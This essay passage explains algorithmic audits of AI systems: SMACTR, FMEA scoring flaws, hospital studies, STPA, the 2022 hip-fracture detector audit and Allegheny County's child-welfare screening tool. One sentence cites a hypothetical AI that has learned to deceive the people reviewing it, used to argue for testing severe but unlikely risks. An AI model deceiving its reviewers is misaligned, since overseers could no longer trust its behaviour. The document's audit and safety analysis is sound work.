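The last row comes from the model card, which describes the detector as unsuitable for judging emotion. The makers labelled smiles by how faces looked and could not know how the people felt. Such misuse belongs in an FMEA for AI even though every part of the booth would be working. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses the term "sociotechnical failure modes" for failures that can start with the technology, its creators, its users or the society around it.

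Company X would have to choose the limits in the final column itself, since Raji and colleagues offer none. It seems wise to set them before testing, because afterwards everyone will know which limits the product can meet.

The limits also determine how many people the auditors need to test. If the camera detects all of 100 smiles in one group, a common statistical rule of thumb implies that its true miss rate for that group could still be about 3 per cent. To tell reliably whether two groups differ by 5 percentage points, the auditors would need several hundred smiles from each.

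### Testing and the ethical risk chart

In the testing stage, the auditors work down the ranking. Raji and colleagues emphasize adversarial testing most, in which testers choose inputs they hope will make the system fail. For the smile detector, they suggest counterfactual examples. A tester might take a photograph that the detector classifies correctly, darken only the skin and run it again. If the answer changes, the change in skin colour caused it. *Gender Shades* could not isolate skin colour in this way. But a digitally darkened face is artificial, so the auditors would still want the volunteers.

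For the child abuse screening tool, the testers would run the model on a varied set of case profiles. They could also change details that correlate with race or poverty, for example by comparing two profiles that differ only in the family's neighbourhood. If the family from the poorer neighbourhood gets a much higher score, the model is using an address as evidence of abuse.

The auditors then rate each risk as high, mid or low in an ethical risk analysis chart, based on its severity and likelihood. They judge severity from the earlier stages, especially the social impact assessment and the interviews, and likelihood from how often the failure occurred during adversarial testing. For example, they might consider a missed smile a moderate harm but rate it a high risk if the camera missed many darker-skinned volunteers. They also add the new results to the FMEA, which may change the order of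 the other risks.

The weak point is the estimate of likelihood. Raji and colleagues describe adversarial testing as a way to provoke failures of very low probability and high severity, and they call it "non-statistical". Testers who go looking for trouble will find more of it than customers do. Suppose they collect 100 awkward pictures, with dim light, hats and tight-lipped smiles, and the camera misses 40 of them. If such customers make up 5 per cent of the booth's trade, and the camera misses 2 per cent of everyone else's smiles, the miss rate in ordinary use is

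0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.039

or about 4 per cent, a tenth of the rate in the test. The auditors can do this sum only if they know how common such customers are, and adversarial testing does not tell them.

Some test inputs have no counterpart in ordinary use. *Two-Face* distorted photographs with visual noise and found that even people could not recognise the small images at the higher levels, so it used less noise on those images. Failures under the stronger noise would have revealed little about how the systems treat real customers.

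The auditors can also underestimate how likely a failure is. If no tester thinks of hats, the failure never occurs in the tests and the auditors mark it as unlikely. An adversarial test can show that a failure is possible and under what conditions it happens. To find out how often it happens, the auditors need to test the booth with a sample of the people who will use it.

### The decisions for the two clients

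In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with Company X's five principles. Unequal miss rates would jeopardise justice, fairness and non-discrimination, and the stored photographs would jeopardise privacy. The auditors and engineers then write a plan together to address the failures the team can fix.

Raji and colleagues suggest several remedies for the booth. The engineers could train a new version of the model on more varied faces. The company could treat a smile as a flattering pose and make no claim about what the customer feels. Customers could choose whether to switch on the smile trigger, and the camera would work normally without it. A notice could explain how the company stores their pictures and asks for consent. Company X could then approve the product.

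Raji and colleagues do not include repeating the tests among these conditions, but they should. Retraining can improve a model's performance for one group while worsening it for another. They cite a warning about this from the engineering literature, "Change Anything Change Everything". For the risk discussed here, approval should depend on the retrained model's miss rate for darker-skinned customers.

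The child abuse tool is much harder to approve, even if the tests go well. In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 reports, and in 100 of them a child is in serious danger. The tool flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900. Social workers then investigate 585 families, 495 of them needlessly, and 10 endangered children go unflagged. Testing can establish these figures fairly precisely, but not whether an agency should accept them, which is partly why Raji and colleagues think Company X might stall or cancel the project.

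### The trouble with multiplying ranks

Many FMEA teams rank their risks by multiplying the grades to get a risk priority number. In the table for the photo booth, a leak of customers' photographs would score 4 × 1 = 4, and a camera that fires too early at older men would score 1 × 4 = 4. The company would therefore give both risks the same priority.

The flaw is more alarming when the stakes are higher. Suppose that, for the child abuse tool, a severity of 1 means an hour of wasted work and a severity of 4 means a death. A likelihood of 1 means once in 10,000 reports, and a likelihood of 4 means once in ten. Over 10,000 reports, a failure that kills one child would then get the same score, 4, as a failure that wastes 1,000 hours of staff time.

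The grades are ranks, so multiplying one by something else gives a number without a clear meaning. A 4 is worse than a 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Engineers can legitimately multiply when they calculate the criticality of a relay because they use measured failure rates and probabilities.

The problems get worse with the usual scales of 1 to 10 and a third grade for how hard the failure is to detect. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe these problems, drawing on earlier work by an engineer named Bowles. Multiplying the three grades gives a score from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different scores are possible, and the second highest is 900. A small change in one grade can also affect scores unevenly. A failure graded 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection scores 192, as does one graded 8, 3 and 8.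 Raising the severity by one point increases the first score to 256 but the second only to 216.

Detection is worth considering because a failure that nobody notices can do damage for longer. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives an example for an AI step in a clinic. A wrong prediction from an unreliable model scored 240, while a human error in interpreting the data scored 120 despite its higher severity. The wrong prediction scored higher because it got the worst possible grade for detection.

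But an optimistic grade for detection can also push a grave failure down the list. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, scored possible failures of an AI system that plans radiotherapy. In one, someone other than an oncologist approves a prescription. The experts graded its severity at 9 out of 10 but thought it would be easy to detect, so it scored 9 × 5 × 2 = 90, below the high-risk threshold of 125 taken from an earlier study. A less severe failure, in which nobody is assigned to check the outlines that the system draws on a scan, scored 6 × 4 × 8 = 192.

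SMACTR's chart avoids this arithmetic by using high, mid and low. Raji and colleagues put risks that are both likely and dangerous at the top, but they give no rule for severe but unlikely risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the extreme example of an AI system that has learned to deceive the people who review its behaviour. This failure is catastrophic, extremely hard to detect, and has a low but above-zero likelihood. A simple safeguard is to test for every severe failure, however unlikely it seems, and use likelihood only to rank the rest. ORCAA comes close to this by attacking a system over every red cell in its matrix.

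### What hospital studies found

A harm that nobody listed gets no grade and therefore no test, however good the arithmetic is. Hospitals have used FMEA since the early 1990s, and researchers there have checked how complete the lists are.

In *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two teams separately analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams came from two hospitals in one English health service trust and included several professions. They described much the same steps, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams also scored the failures so differently that they would have prioritised different problems.

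A method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams may have missed. If two independent searches find 50 items each, with 17 in common, the estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147. The teams named 83 between them. The estimate assumes that every failure is equally easy to think of, which is surely false, and obscure failures would make the true number higher. The teams may also have described some of the same failures in different words, which would make it lower.

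In their 2012 study, the researchers checked the same two analyses in four ways. First, one of them spent two weeks following pharmacists round the wards and watching nurses prepare the drugs. She saw the main steps the teams had mapped, so the teams had understood the process.

Next, they asked 56 other staff members to comment on the lists. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One named important omissions, such as failing to check for allergies or to record the patient's weight and age, and disagreed with some of the scores. Three replies are too few to show how common such disagreement was.

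The third check compared the lists with incidents that staff had reported over three years. The two teams of professionals had considered dozens of ways treatment could go wrong, but nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

The teams' grades did not match the reports either. They expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the teams, because staff report only a fraction of what goes wrong. In one comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, reporting systems caught about 6 per cent of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' records. But under-reporting cannot explain why the teams overlooked omitted doses. The scoring method itself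 failed the final check because it multiplies ranks.

FMEAs of AI systems have similar gaps. Experts had analysed the radiotherapy planner twice before Nair and colleagues did, listing 68 failures for one type of treatment and then 290 for the wider system. Working from suggestions drafted by language models, Nair and colleagues added 79 more. One was that the planner's output might be biased against patients from specific ethnic groups, a harm that auditors should catch early in a scoping stage like SMACTR's.

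### A guide to thought or a safety certificate

Defenders of FMEA reply that it is meant to get people from different jobs to discuss together what could go wrong, not to certify that a process is safe. PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration* (2009) calls the version used in American veterans' hospitals, with its scales of 1 to 4, an invaluable tool for patient safety. Shebl and colleagues partly agree. They think scores can guide a team's discussion, as long as lowering the scores does not become the aim.

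A recent trial partly supports the defenders. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method was introduced in the children's department of a Finnish university hospital. Small teams examined eight processes, found 59 possible failures and planned 52 corrective actions. Most teams needed only two meetings, and the researchers judged the method suitable. But staff had proposed 19 topics, and seven of the analyses never took place because people lacked time. The researchers also point out that FMEA studies usually recommend actions but seldom report whether failures became rarer afterwards.

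The defence works better for a hospital team looking for improvements than for an AI audit. In SMACTR, auditors use the ranking to decide what to test, so a risk left off the list will also be missing from the evidence the company uses to approve a launch.

Teams can lengthen the list fairly easily. Shebl and colleagues recommend that they consult incident reports and earlier audits as well as their own experience. An organisation can also appoint two teams, as Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake did in a Sri Lankan hospital pharmacy (*Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, 2021). *TAI-PRM*, a framework for managing risk in AI projects, gives teams five places to look: equipment, people, data, the user interface and the algorithm. The auditors could also reserve some testing time for ordinary people to use the product without a script, since they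 may run into failures that are not on anyone's list.

### Failures that lie between the parts

FMEA divides a system into parts or steps and examines each in turn, so it can miss problems that arise from how they interact. Leveson and Thomas developed an alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which does not involve estimating likelihood. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller. Next, they ask how each instruction could do harm if it were wrong, missing or badly timed. Finally, they ask what could cause each of these failures.

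In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on products that generate images from text. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such products and held workshops with 15 artists. In one exercise, they analysed the filters that developers apply to training data. Using FMEA, they identified 22 possible failures, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words used by particular social groups, making the product less useful to artists from those groups. With STPA, they found this problem too, along with failures in how teams work together, such as the responsible AI team sending its requirements too late for the engineers to build the filters.

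Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, which is little time for a large company. But the researchers warn that the results depend heavily on how the analysts draw the system. They compared their findings with published research and did not test whether the failures occur in a real product.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI in a method called PHASE. One of its three cases was a Dutch system, still in development, to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system is meant to advise doctors, but if the hospital requires them to act on its warnings, it in effect controls them. A doctor who does not understand why the alarm went off might then order the wrong tests. An analysis that treats the model as one component with an error rate would probably miss this, since the harm depends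 on a hospital rule. Analysts using PHASE also consider what happens when developers retrain a model or people find new uses for it, because the safeguards may no longer fit.

The same approach would add a test for Company X's child abuse tool. The diagram would include the social worker, the supervisor and the agency's rules as well as the model. If a supervisor demanded a written explanation only when a social worker disagreed with a high score, busy staff would have a reason to agree, and needless investigations could increase even if the model's accuracy stayed the same. To test for this, the auditors would give social workers the same practice cases with and without the score, under the agency's real rules, and compare their decisions.

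## The audit of a hip fracture detector, 2022

SMACTR's first examples were fictional, but in April 2022, doctors and computer scientists published a version of the method for medicine, along with an audit of a real system that looks for broken hips on x-rays. Liu, Glocker and colleagues set out the steps in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022). Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues applied those steps to the detector and reported the results in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022). They had searched for earlier audits of medical AI and knew of none.

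Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist who worked on both papers, carried out the audit. She used a list of risks drawn up in advance and also reviewed the errors the detector made, so readers can see which method led to the most worrying finding.

### Scoping without an ethical review

Liu and colleagues replace SMACTR's ethical review and social impact assessment with a statement of intended use and a statement of intended impact. They reason that people who build medical AI already share the aims of improving health care and distributing its benefits fairly, so auditors do not have to work out those aims each time.

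The intended use statement covers what the system does, which patients it is for, who uses it and what staff do with the result. The hip detector looks for fractures at the top of the thigh bone. If it reports one, staff admit the patient under the orthopaedic team and book further imaging if necessary.

The intended impact statement describes how the system should change patients' care. For the hip detector, the hoped-for effects were faster admission and surgery, fewer unnecessary scans and better health afterwards. Doctors fail to reach a diagnosis from the first x-ray in up to 10 per cent of patients with a suspected hip fracture, mostly because some fractures are hard to see. Those patients have more imaging, and only about a third of them have a fracture.

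A hospital can compare the developer's statement of intended use with its own plans, and any mismatch suggests where an auditor might find errors. The statement is also harder to change than a company's AI principles, because a substantial change to the intended use may require a regulator to review the product again.

People who agree on the aims of medicine can still disagree about whether a particular use of AI is acceptable. Ordering fewer scans saves money and spares patients a wait, but it could also mean missing more fractures, and somebody has to decide how to balance the two. Software that decides which patients a hospital sends home first would be more contentious than a fracture detector. Under SMACTR, a board that includes outsiders would at least discuss such a use, but the medical version has no such board.

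Liu and colleagues keep part of the ethical work. They ask auditors to name any outcome so severe that it should never happen, as hospitals do with surgery on the wrong limb, and they treat unequal performance between groups of patients as a matter of justice. A draft of the method in Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), listed medical ethicists among the people who might help with an audit. The published version mentions domain experts but not ethicists.

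This is probably a reasonable tradeoff for a fracture detector. Few people would object to finding broken hips sooner, and the time is better spent examining how the detector could fail.

### The detector against the doctors

The detector is a neural network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained on 45,786 x-ray images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 11 per cent of them with fractures. They left out hips with metal implants (18,981 of 69,344, 27 per cent) because they considered fractures after surgery a different kind of injury. The system can recognise such hips and set them aside automatically.

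To compare the detector with doctors, the researchers used 400 hips, half of them fractured, from emergency patients who were not in the training data. They relied on x-ray reports, later scans and surgical records to establish which hips were broken. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the same images on the high-quality monitors that their professional standards require.

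The detector gives each hip a score and reports a fracture if the score reaches a threshold of 0.62. The researchers chose this threshold using the training hospital's development data, aiming to match the sensitivity of the best doctor. Sensitivity is the share of fractures that the detector finds, and specificity is the share of unbroken hips that it clears.

They also calculated the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen broken hip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unbroken one. A perfect detector would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

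| Test | AUC | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in Adelaide, threshold 0.62 | 0.994 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| Best result by any doctor in Adelaide | – | 94.5 | 97.5 |
| Detector at Stanford, threshold 0.62 | 0.980 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| Detector at Stanford, threshold 0.0001 | 0.980 | 97.4 | 87.8 |

The five radiologists together had an AUC of 0.969, so the detector did better. Part of its lead came from how the researchers counted the radiologists' answers. A radiologist could reply that a hip was probably broken but needed another scan, and the researchers counted this as not finding the fracture, because the detector was supposed to save patients from extra scans. When they counted the uncertain answers as fractures instead, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, which closed more than half the gap. The radiologists also had none of the notes that usually come with a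 request for an x-ray.

Even so, a hospital manager reading the first two rows of the table would have good reason to buy the detector.

### The same threshold in California

The third row gives the results when the researchers ran the detector, unchanged, on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them broken. It missed ten of the 40 fractures, compared with nine of 200 in Adelaide. Because the sample had only 40 fractures, the true sensitivity at Stanford could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86 per cent, but even the top of that range is well below the Adelaide result. The researchers concluded that this drop in sensitivity would make the system clinically unusable at Stanford.

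The AUC hardly changed because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a broken hip scores 0.9 in Adelaide and a similar one scores 0.5 at Stanford, while an unbroken hip scores 0.1 in Adelaide and 0.00001 at Stanford. The broken hip ranks above the unbroken one in both places, so the AUC is the same. But the broken hip at Stanford falls below the 0.62 threshold, so the detector reports no fracture.

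With the threshold lowered to 0.0001, the detector again found more than 95 per cent of the fractures, but it also raised false alarms on five of the 41 unbroken hips. The researchers picked that threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so another hospital could not just copy it. It would have to collect its own x-rays, establish which hips were broken, and then set a threshold. Oakden-Rayner admitted in the thesis to having no reasonable explanation for the shift.

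Testing the detector on another hospital's patients was enough for the researchers to discover this, without a list of failure modes. Such a test is close to what the FDA means by validation. A company that ran it but reported only the AUC would still have missed the finding.

### Ranking risks on scales of 1 to 4

Oakden-Rayner then followed the medical version of SMACTR. In the mapping stage, the auditor draws two maps, one of the AI system and one of the clinical task around it. The second includes what happens before the x-ray reaches the detector, what staff do afterwards, and which patients or images might be unusual. The auditor uses both maps to carry out an FMEA.

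For the hip detector, severity ran from 1 (a minor failure that injured nobody and needed no intervention) to 4 (a catastrophic failure that could cause injury, death or an extreme loss of trust). Likelihood ran from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day).

Oakden-Rayner left out the grade for ease of detection because staff could not easily have noticed most of the detector's failures in the existing workflow, so nearly every risk would have got the same grade. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order. The difficulty of noticing failures is itself worrying because emergency doctors often begin treatment before a radiologist has written a formal report, so they could act on a wrong answer before anyone had checked it.

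Liu and colleagues warn that the risk priority number does not measure safety, and that nobody should set a cut-off below which a risk counts as acceptable. They cite the hospital research showing that FMEAs can be incomplete and inconsistent, and recommend the method as a way to start people thinking. They therefore pair it with tests, some of which do not depend on the list.

### Three kinds of test

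The first kind is exploratory error analysis. The auditor looks at every missed fracture, then every false alarm, and asks what they have in common. Correctly classified cases are useful for comparison. The auditor also looks for surprising errors, such as a fracture so obvious that no doctor would miss it.

In subgroup testing, the auditor measures performance separately for defined groups. Some groups come from information that hospitals already record, such as age and sex. Others are specific to the task, and the auditor chooses them using the FMEA. Hospital records seldom label task-specific features, such as a fracture with little displacement, so somebody has to look through the x-rays and add the labels. The auditor uses the FMEA's ranking to decide which labels are worth the time.

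Liu and colleagues illustrate why such labels matter with a system for detecting a collapsed lung on chest x-rays. Doctors treat this condition by inserting a drain, which is visible on the x-ray. The system had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without, because it had partly learned to recognise the drain. It therefore worked worst for the patients doctors most need help finding.

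The third kind is adversarial testing, which SMACTR's auditors also use. In one study that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers showed that the position of a patient's shoulders and the left and right markers on an x-ray could mislead a COVID-19 detector. An auditor needs to suspect a particular weakness before testing for it this way, and that suspicion can come from an earlier test or from the FMEA.

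| Test | Where the auditor starts | Can it find a risk missing from the FMEA? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory error analysis | The errors the system has made | Yes, if the sample contains such errors and the auditor sees the pattern |
| Subgroup testing by patient | Characteristics that the hospital records | Yes, but only for those characteristics |
| Subgroup testing by task | Groups chosen with the FMEA | Only by luck |
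| Adversarial testing | A suspected weakness or a worst case | Sometimes, if the suspicion came from elsewhere |

The researchers described subgroup tests and an exploratory error analysis. They tested six groups by age and sex and nine by the type or position of the fracture, which a radiologist had defined in advance. They saw no obviously abnormal behaviour in any group. The detector's AUC was slightly lower for patients over 80, but so was the radiologists'. The researchers could not test for differences by race or ethnicity because they did not have the data.

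### Six hips with unusual bones

The detector missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm on the 400 hips, an overall error rate of 2.5 per cent. Oakden-Rayner reviewed the errors and found that hips with abnormal bones or joints appeared more often than expected. The researchers then checked all 400 images for such cases and found six. Some showed changes in the bone's internal pattern from Paget's disease, a disorder of bone renewal, and others had a severely deformed femoral head, the ball of the hip joint.

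The detector got three of the six hips wrong, an error rate of 50 per cent. It missed two of the three broken hips and raised a false alarm on one of the three unbroken ones, its only false alarm in the whole set. On the other 394 hips, it made seven errors, or 1.8 per cent.

The error review found this group, which the planned tests had missed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe it as separate from the groups they had chosen in advance, and nobody had labelled the cases until the errors drew attention to them. The FMEA may have mentioned unusual bones, but it did not lead to a test of them. The clearest weakness the audit found in the detector's reading of x-rays therefore came from the error review, the part of the method that depends least on foresight.

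An auditor might reasonably have foreseen the problem with abnormal bones. Radiologists know that Paget's disease changes how bone looks, and the method has auditors list unusual features of the images during mapping. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and a radiologist could also list dozens of other conditions that alter a hip. The finding makes the next audit easier, because anyone checking a fracture detector can now list abnormal bones from the start. Liu and colleagues ask auditors to record such lessons for this purpose.

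The error review also turned up a badly displaced fracture that the detector had missed but a doctor would have spotted easily. A heat map of the image areas that most influenced the detector offered a possible explanation. The detector tended to rely on the inner edge of the bone, which forms part of Shenton's line, a curve that doctors also use. In this patient, the broken pieces happened to form a plausible curve. The researchers stress that they can conclude little from one error, and that such heat maps are known to be unreliable.

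The planned subgroup tests did not reveal that miss. The detector's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, because a fracture that scores below 0.62 can still score higher than the unbroken hips. As at Stanford, the AUC did not reflect an error that would have mattered to a patient. Auditors who test subgroups should therefore count the errors at the threshold that staff will use.

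### How a rare group disappears in an average

Suppose that hips with abnormal bones make up 1 per cent of a hospital's x-rays and that the detector gets half of them wrong. Their contribution to the overall error rate is

0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005

or half a percentage point. A hospital that measured an error rate of 2.3 per cent instead of 1.8 would hardly notice, although a patient with Paget's disease would be getting an answer no better than a coin toss.

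A small test might not include such a patient at all. The chance that a random sample of 200 hips contains none is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13 per cent. Including a few is no guarantee either, because an error review can only start from errors. Each hip in the sample has a 0.5 per cent chance of being both abnormal and misread, so the chance that 200 hips contain no such error is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

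Doubling the sample to 400, the size of the Adelaide set, reduces that chance to about 13 per cent. But a single odd-looking error would probably not strike anyone as a pattern. Under these assumptions, another careful auditor with a different 400 hips would have only about a one in three chance of seeing three or more, the number Oakden-Rayner had to work with. Exploratory error analysis can find risks that nobody listed, but for rare groups its success depends heavily on sample size.

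Listing the group in advance makes the audit depend much less on luck. An auditor who already suspects that the detector may fail on abnormal bones can search the hospital's records for patients with Paget's disease and test 100 of them. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, the auditor would need to sample about 10,000 hips at random to find 100 such cases.

### Small groups and many comparisons

Three errors out of six are not enough to establish an error rate. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. Even the low end is far above the detector's overall rate, which is some reason for concern.

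Oakden-Rayner looked at the errors first and then defined a group around what they shared, so the probability of the result arising by chance can't be calculated as if the group had been chosen beforehand. For a group of six chosen beforehand, the probability that at least three of ten errors falling at random among 400 hips would land in it is about one in 4,600. But a reviewer who looks hard enough will find something shared by ten errors on almost any set of images.

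Testing many groups can also produce false alarms, even when the groups are chosen in advance. If an auditor tests 15 groups and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking abnormal through bad luck alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. This assumes the groups are independent, which they are not, so the figure is only illustrative.

The opposite mistake is perhaps more dangerous. Only nine fractures in the test were subtle, with little or no visible step in the bone. Doctors miss this kind most often on the first x-ray, so it is where a detector could help most. It was the only planned group in which the radiologists had a higher AUC than the detector, 0.982 against 0.964. With nine cases, this difference could easily be chance. But even if the detector had found all nine, its true miss rate for such fractures could have been as high as 28 per cent.

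Liu and colleagues accept these limits and say that auditors should use subgroup tests to find possible dangers, then confirm them in a large enough sample. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues likewise ran no significance tests on the subgroups, and described their aim as discovering potential problems rather than proving them. This defence is sensible provided that somebody does the larger test. The researchers could have started with the 4,577 emergency x-rays from which their 400 hips came. If 1 per cent showed abnormal hips, the set would contain about 46 of them. Testing those would narrow the range for a 50 per cent error rate to about 15 percentage points either way.

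Until then, an audit should record the result for a small group as unknown. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* gives the example of a hospital assessing software to flag urgent chest x-rays. If a group of patients has too few cases for a stable estimate, the hospital's committee records a gap in the evidence and does not assume that the software is safe for them. It might then have radiologists check those patients' images more closely, or stop the software from setting their priority on its own.

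### Remedies, including a narrower use

How an auditor can respond to a failure depends on who the auditor is. Developers can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, or give more weight to the examples they have. They can also move the threshold, which reduces either missed fractures or false alarms but increases the other. A hospital that has bought the product usually can't retrain it or move the threshold, but it can have a doctor check the results, restrict which patients the system is used on, or stop using it. Liu and colleagues also suggest that hospitals agree on a minimum level of performance beforehand and withdraw a system at once if it falls below that level, so that nobody has to debate the decision during a crisis.

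For the hip detector, they recommended watching for false alarms in patients with deformed hips. If further cases confirmed the problem, the developers could change the intended use to exclude those patients. The test results would then change the statement of intended use that the auditor wrote during scoping, at the start of the audit.

China's medical device regulator already works in a similar way. It requires developers to report how performance varies with factors such as age, sex, type of disease and scanner, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Developers can then put restrictions and warnings in the instructions for users. The developers of one system for detecting narrowed heart arteries worked with 45 hospitals and compared results by sex, age, region and brand of scanner.

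A narrower use protects patients only if staff can tell who is excluded before they rely on the answer. This is easy with metal implants, because the hip system detects them and sets those images aside. Deformed hips are harder to exclude, because an emergency doctor may not know that a patient has Paget's disease. If a radiologist has to inspect every x-ray for it first, the detector saves less time. The developers could train another model to spot abnormal bones, but an auditor would then have to test that model too.

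Exclusion also disadvantages the people excluded. Liu and colleagues worry that it could legitimise a two-tier health service in which some groups get worse care. The hip detector already leaves out more than a quarter of the hips in the Adelaide data because of metalwork. If it does speed up surgery, patients with metalwork or deformed bones will wait longer than everyone else. They are still better off waiting for a radiologist than getting a wrong answer quickly, so exclusion seems right as a temporary measure. It becomes harder to defend if the developers never collect the x-rays needed to include these patients.

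### Auditing after a system goes into use

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues planned to test the detector next in a randomised trial, since an audit of old x-rays cannot show how doctors will use the detector's answers. Liu and colleagues also want hospitals to repeat audits once a system is in use, but do not specify who should do them. Auditing takes both clinical and computing skills, which medical schools do not teach together. In the hip study, the auditor had helped plan the experiments and labelled much of the data. This is normal for an internal audit, but it means one radiologist's judgement shaped both the planned groups and the search for unplanned ones.

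The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to audit its AI systems regularly. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) quotes Oakden-Rayner as saying that such professional bodies were adding audits to their practice standards.

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now does some of this routinely. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic's radiology department monitors 17 algorithms that its staff developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. In spring 2024, the department began writing a monitoring plan for each algorithm, including an analysis of risks and hazards. It logs failures as part of what the researchers call an "ongoing medical algorithm audit" and reviews each algorithm once a year.

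The staff separate technical failures, in which the software produces nothing, from algorithmic failures, in which it produces something unhelpful, such as an outline around the wrong part of a scan. Computers can report technical failures automatically, but people have to notice and report algorithmic ones. With three of the algorithms, specialists correct the outlines by hand. The department keeps the corrected versions and can compare them with the originals, which gives it a steady supply of errors to review.

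Several of the problems they found were unrelated to model quality. One algorithm, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, stopped running because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the hospital's software no longer sent those scans to it. Staff noticed when the weekly count of runs fell to zero. Another algorithm, which outlines blood vessels in the head and neck, often produced no output. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median time for the job rose from 19 minutes to 44.

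An auditor testing either model on stored images before launch could easily have missed both problems. The Mayo Clinic's checks are good at catching an algorithm that stops working, but it is harder for them to catch a detector that keeps running and misreads one rare kind of hip. The weekly counts would look normal, so staff would have to recognise the individual mistakes.

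## Welfare systems that were reviewed first and tested later

Broad agreement about aims let Liu and colleagues leave the ethical review out of their medical audit, but welfare agencies cannot count on such agreement. An official may see an investigation as help when the family sees it as a threat. Two governments reviewed the ethics of their models first and tested them on real cases later. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania still uses its model to score reports of child neglect. Amsterdam abandoned a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation.

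### A score for reports of neglect

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a real counterpart to the child abuse client that Raji and colleagues invented. Allegheny County's child welfare office began using it in August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse, so the tool covers only other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy and drug use by parents. These made up 79 per cent of all reports in 2017. For each one, a call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

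The county's Department of Human Services describes the model in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The developers built it from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, using about 800 pieces of administrative data. The model estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the family again, but the county dropped that target because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

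The software turns each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and gives the household the highest score of any child in it. Under the current rules, if that score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives there, the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the investigators who visit the family never see the score.

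### The ethical analysis and its conditions

The county asked Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, to review the plan. *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017) discusses a proposed tool and draws on technical papers from early 2016, although the published version is dated April 2017, eight months after the launch.

Dare and Gambrill mainly argued that a fair judgement of the tool has to weigh its errors against those of human screeners, who already decide every day which families to investigate and who also make mistakes and have biases. They held that predictive models make fewer errors than manual checklists or experienced professionals, and they found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument.

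They also thought the timing mattered. The project team had decided to score families only after a call, rather than score every child at birth. A call gives the county some reason to look at a family's records without permission, and waiting for one limits how many families the county scores.

Race was a harder problem. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system. If bias explained part of that difference, a model trained on the records could repeat it. Dare and Gambrill compared this with predictive policing, where past stops of young Black men can lead to more stops. They thought child welfare was different because a high score leads to a home visit, where a professional can learn the family's real situation and offer help.

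That argument depends on families experiencing the visit as help. Parents who had been investigated could have said whether it felt like help, but two academics wrote the review, and it records no interviews with families.

Dare and Gambrill concluded that the tool was "ethically appropriate", provided the county followed their recommendations. They advised it to leave room for professional judgement, train staff to expect errors, restrict who saw the scores, offer effective and supportive services, monitor the results and fund all of this properly. They did not say what result should lead the county to withdraw the tool.

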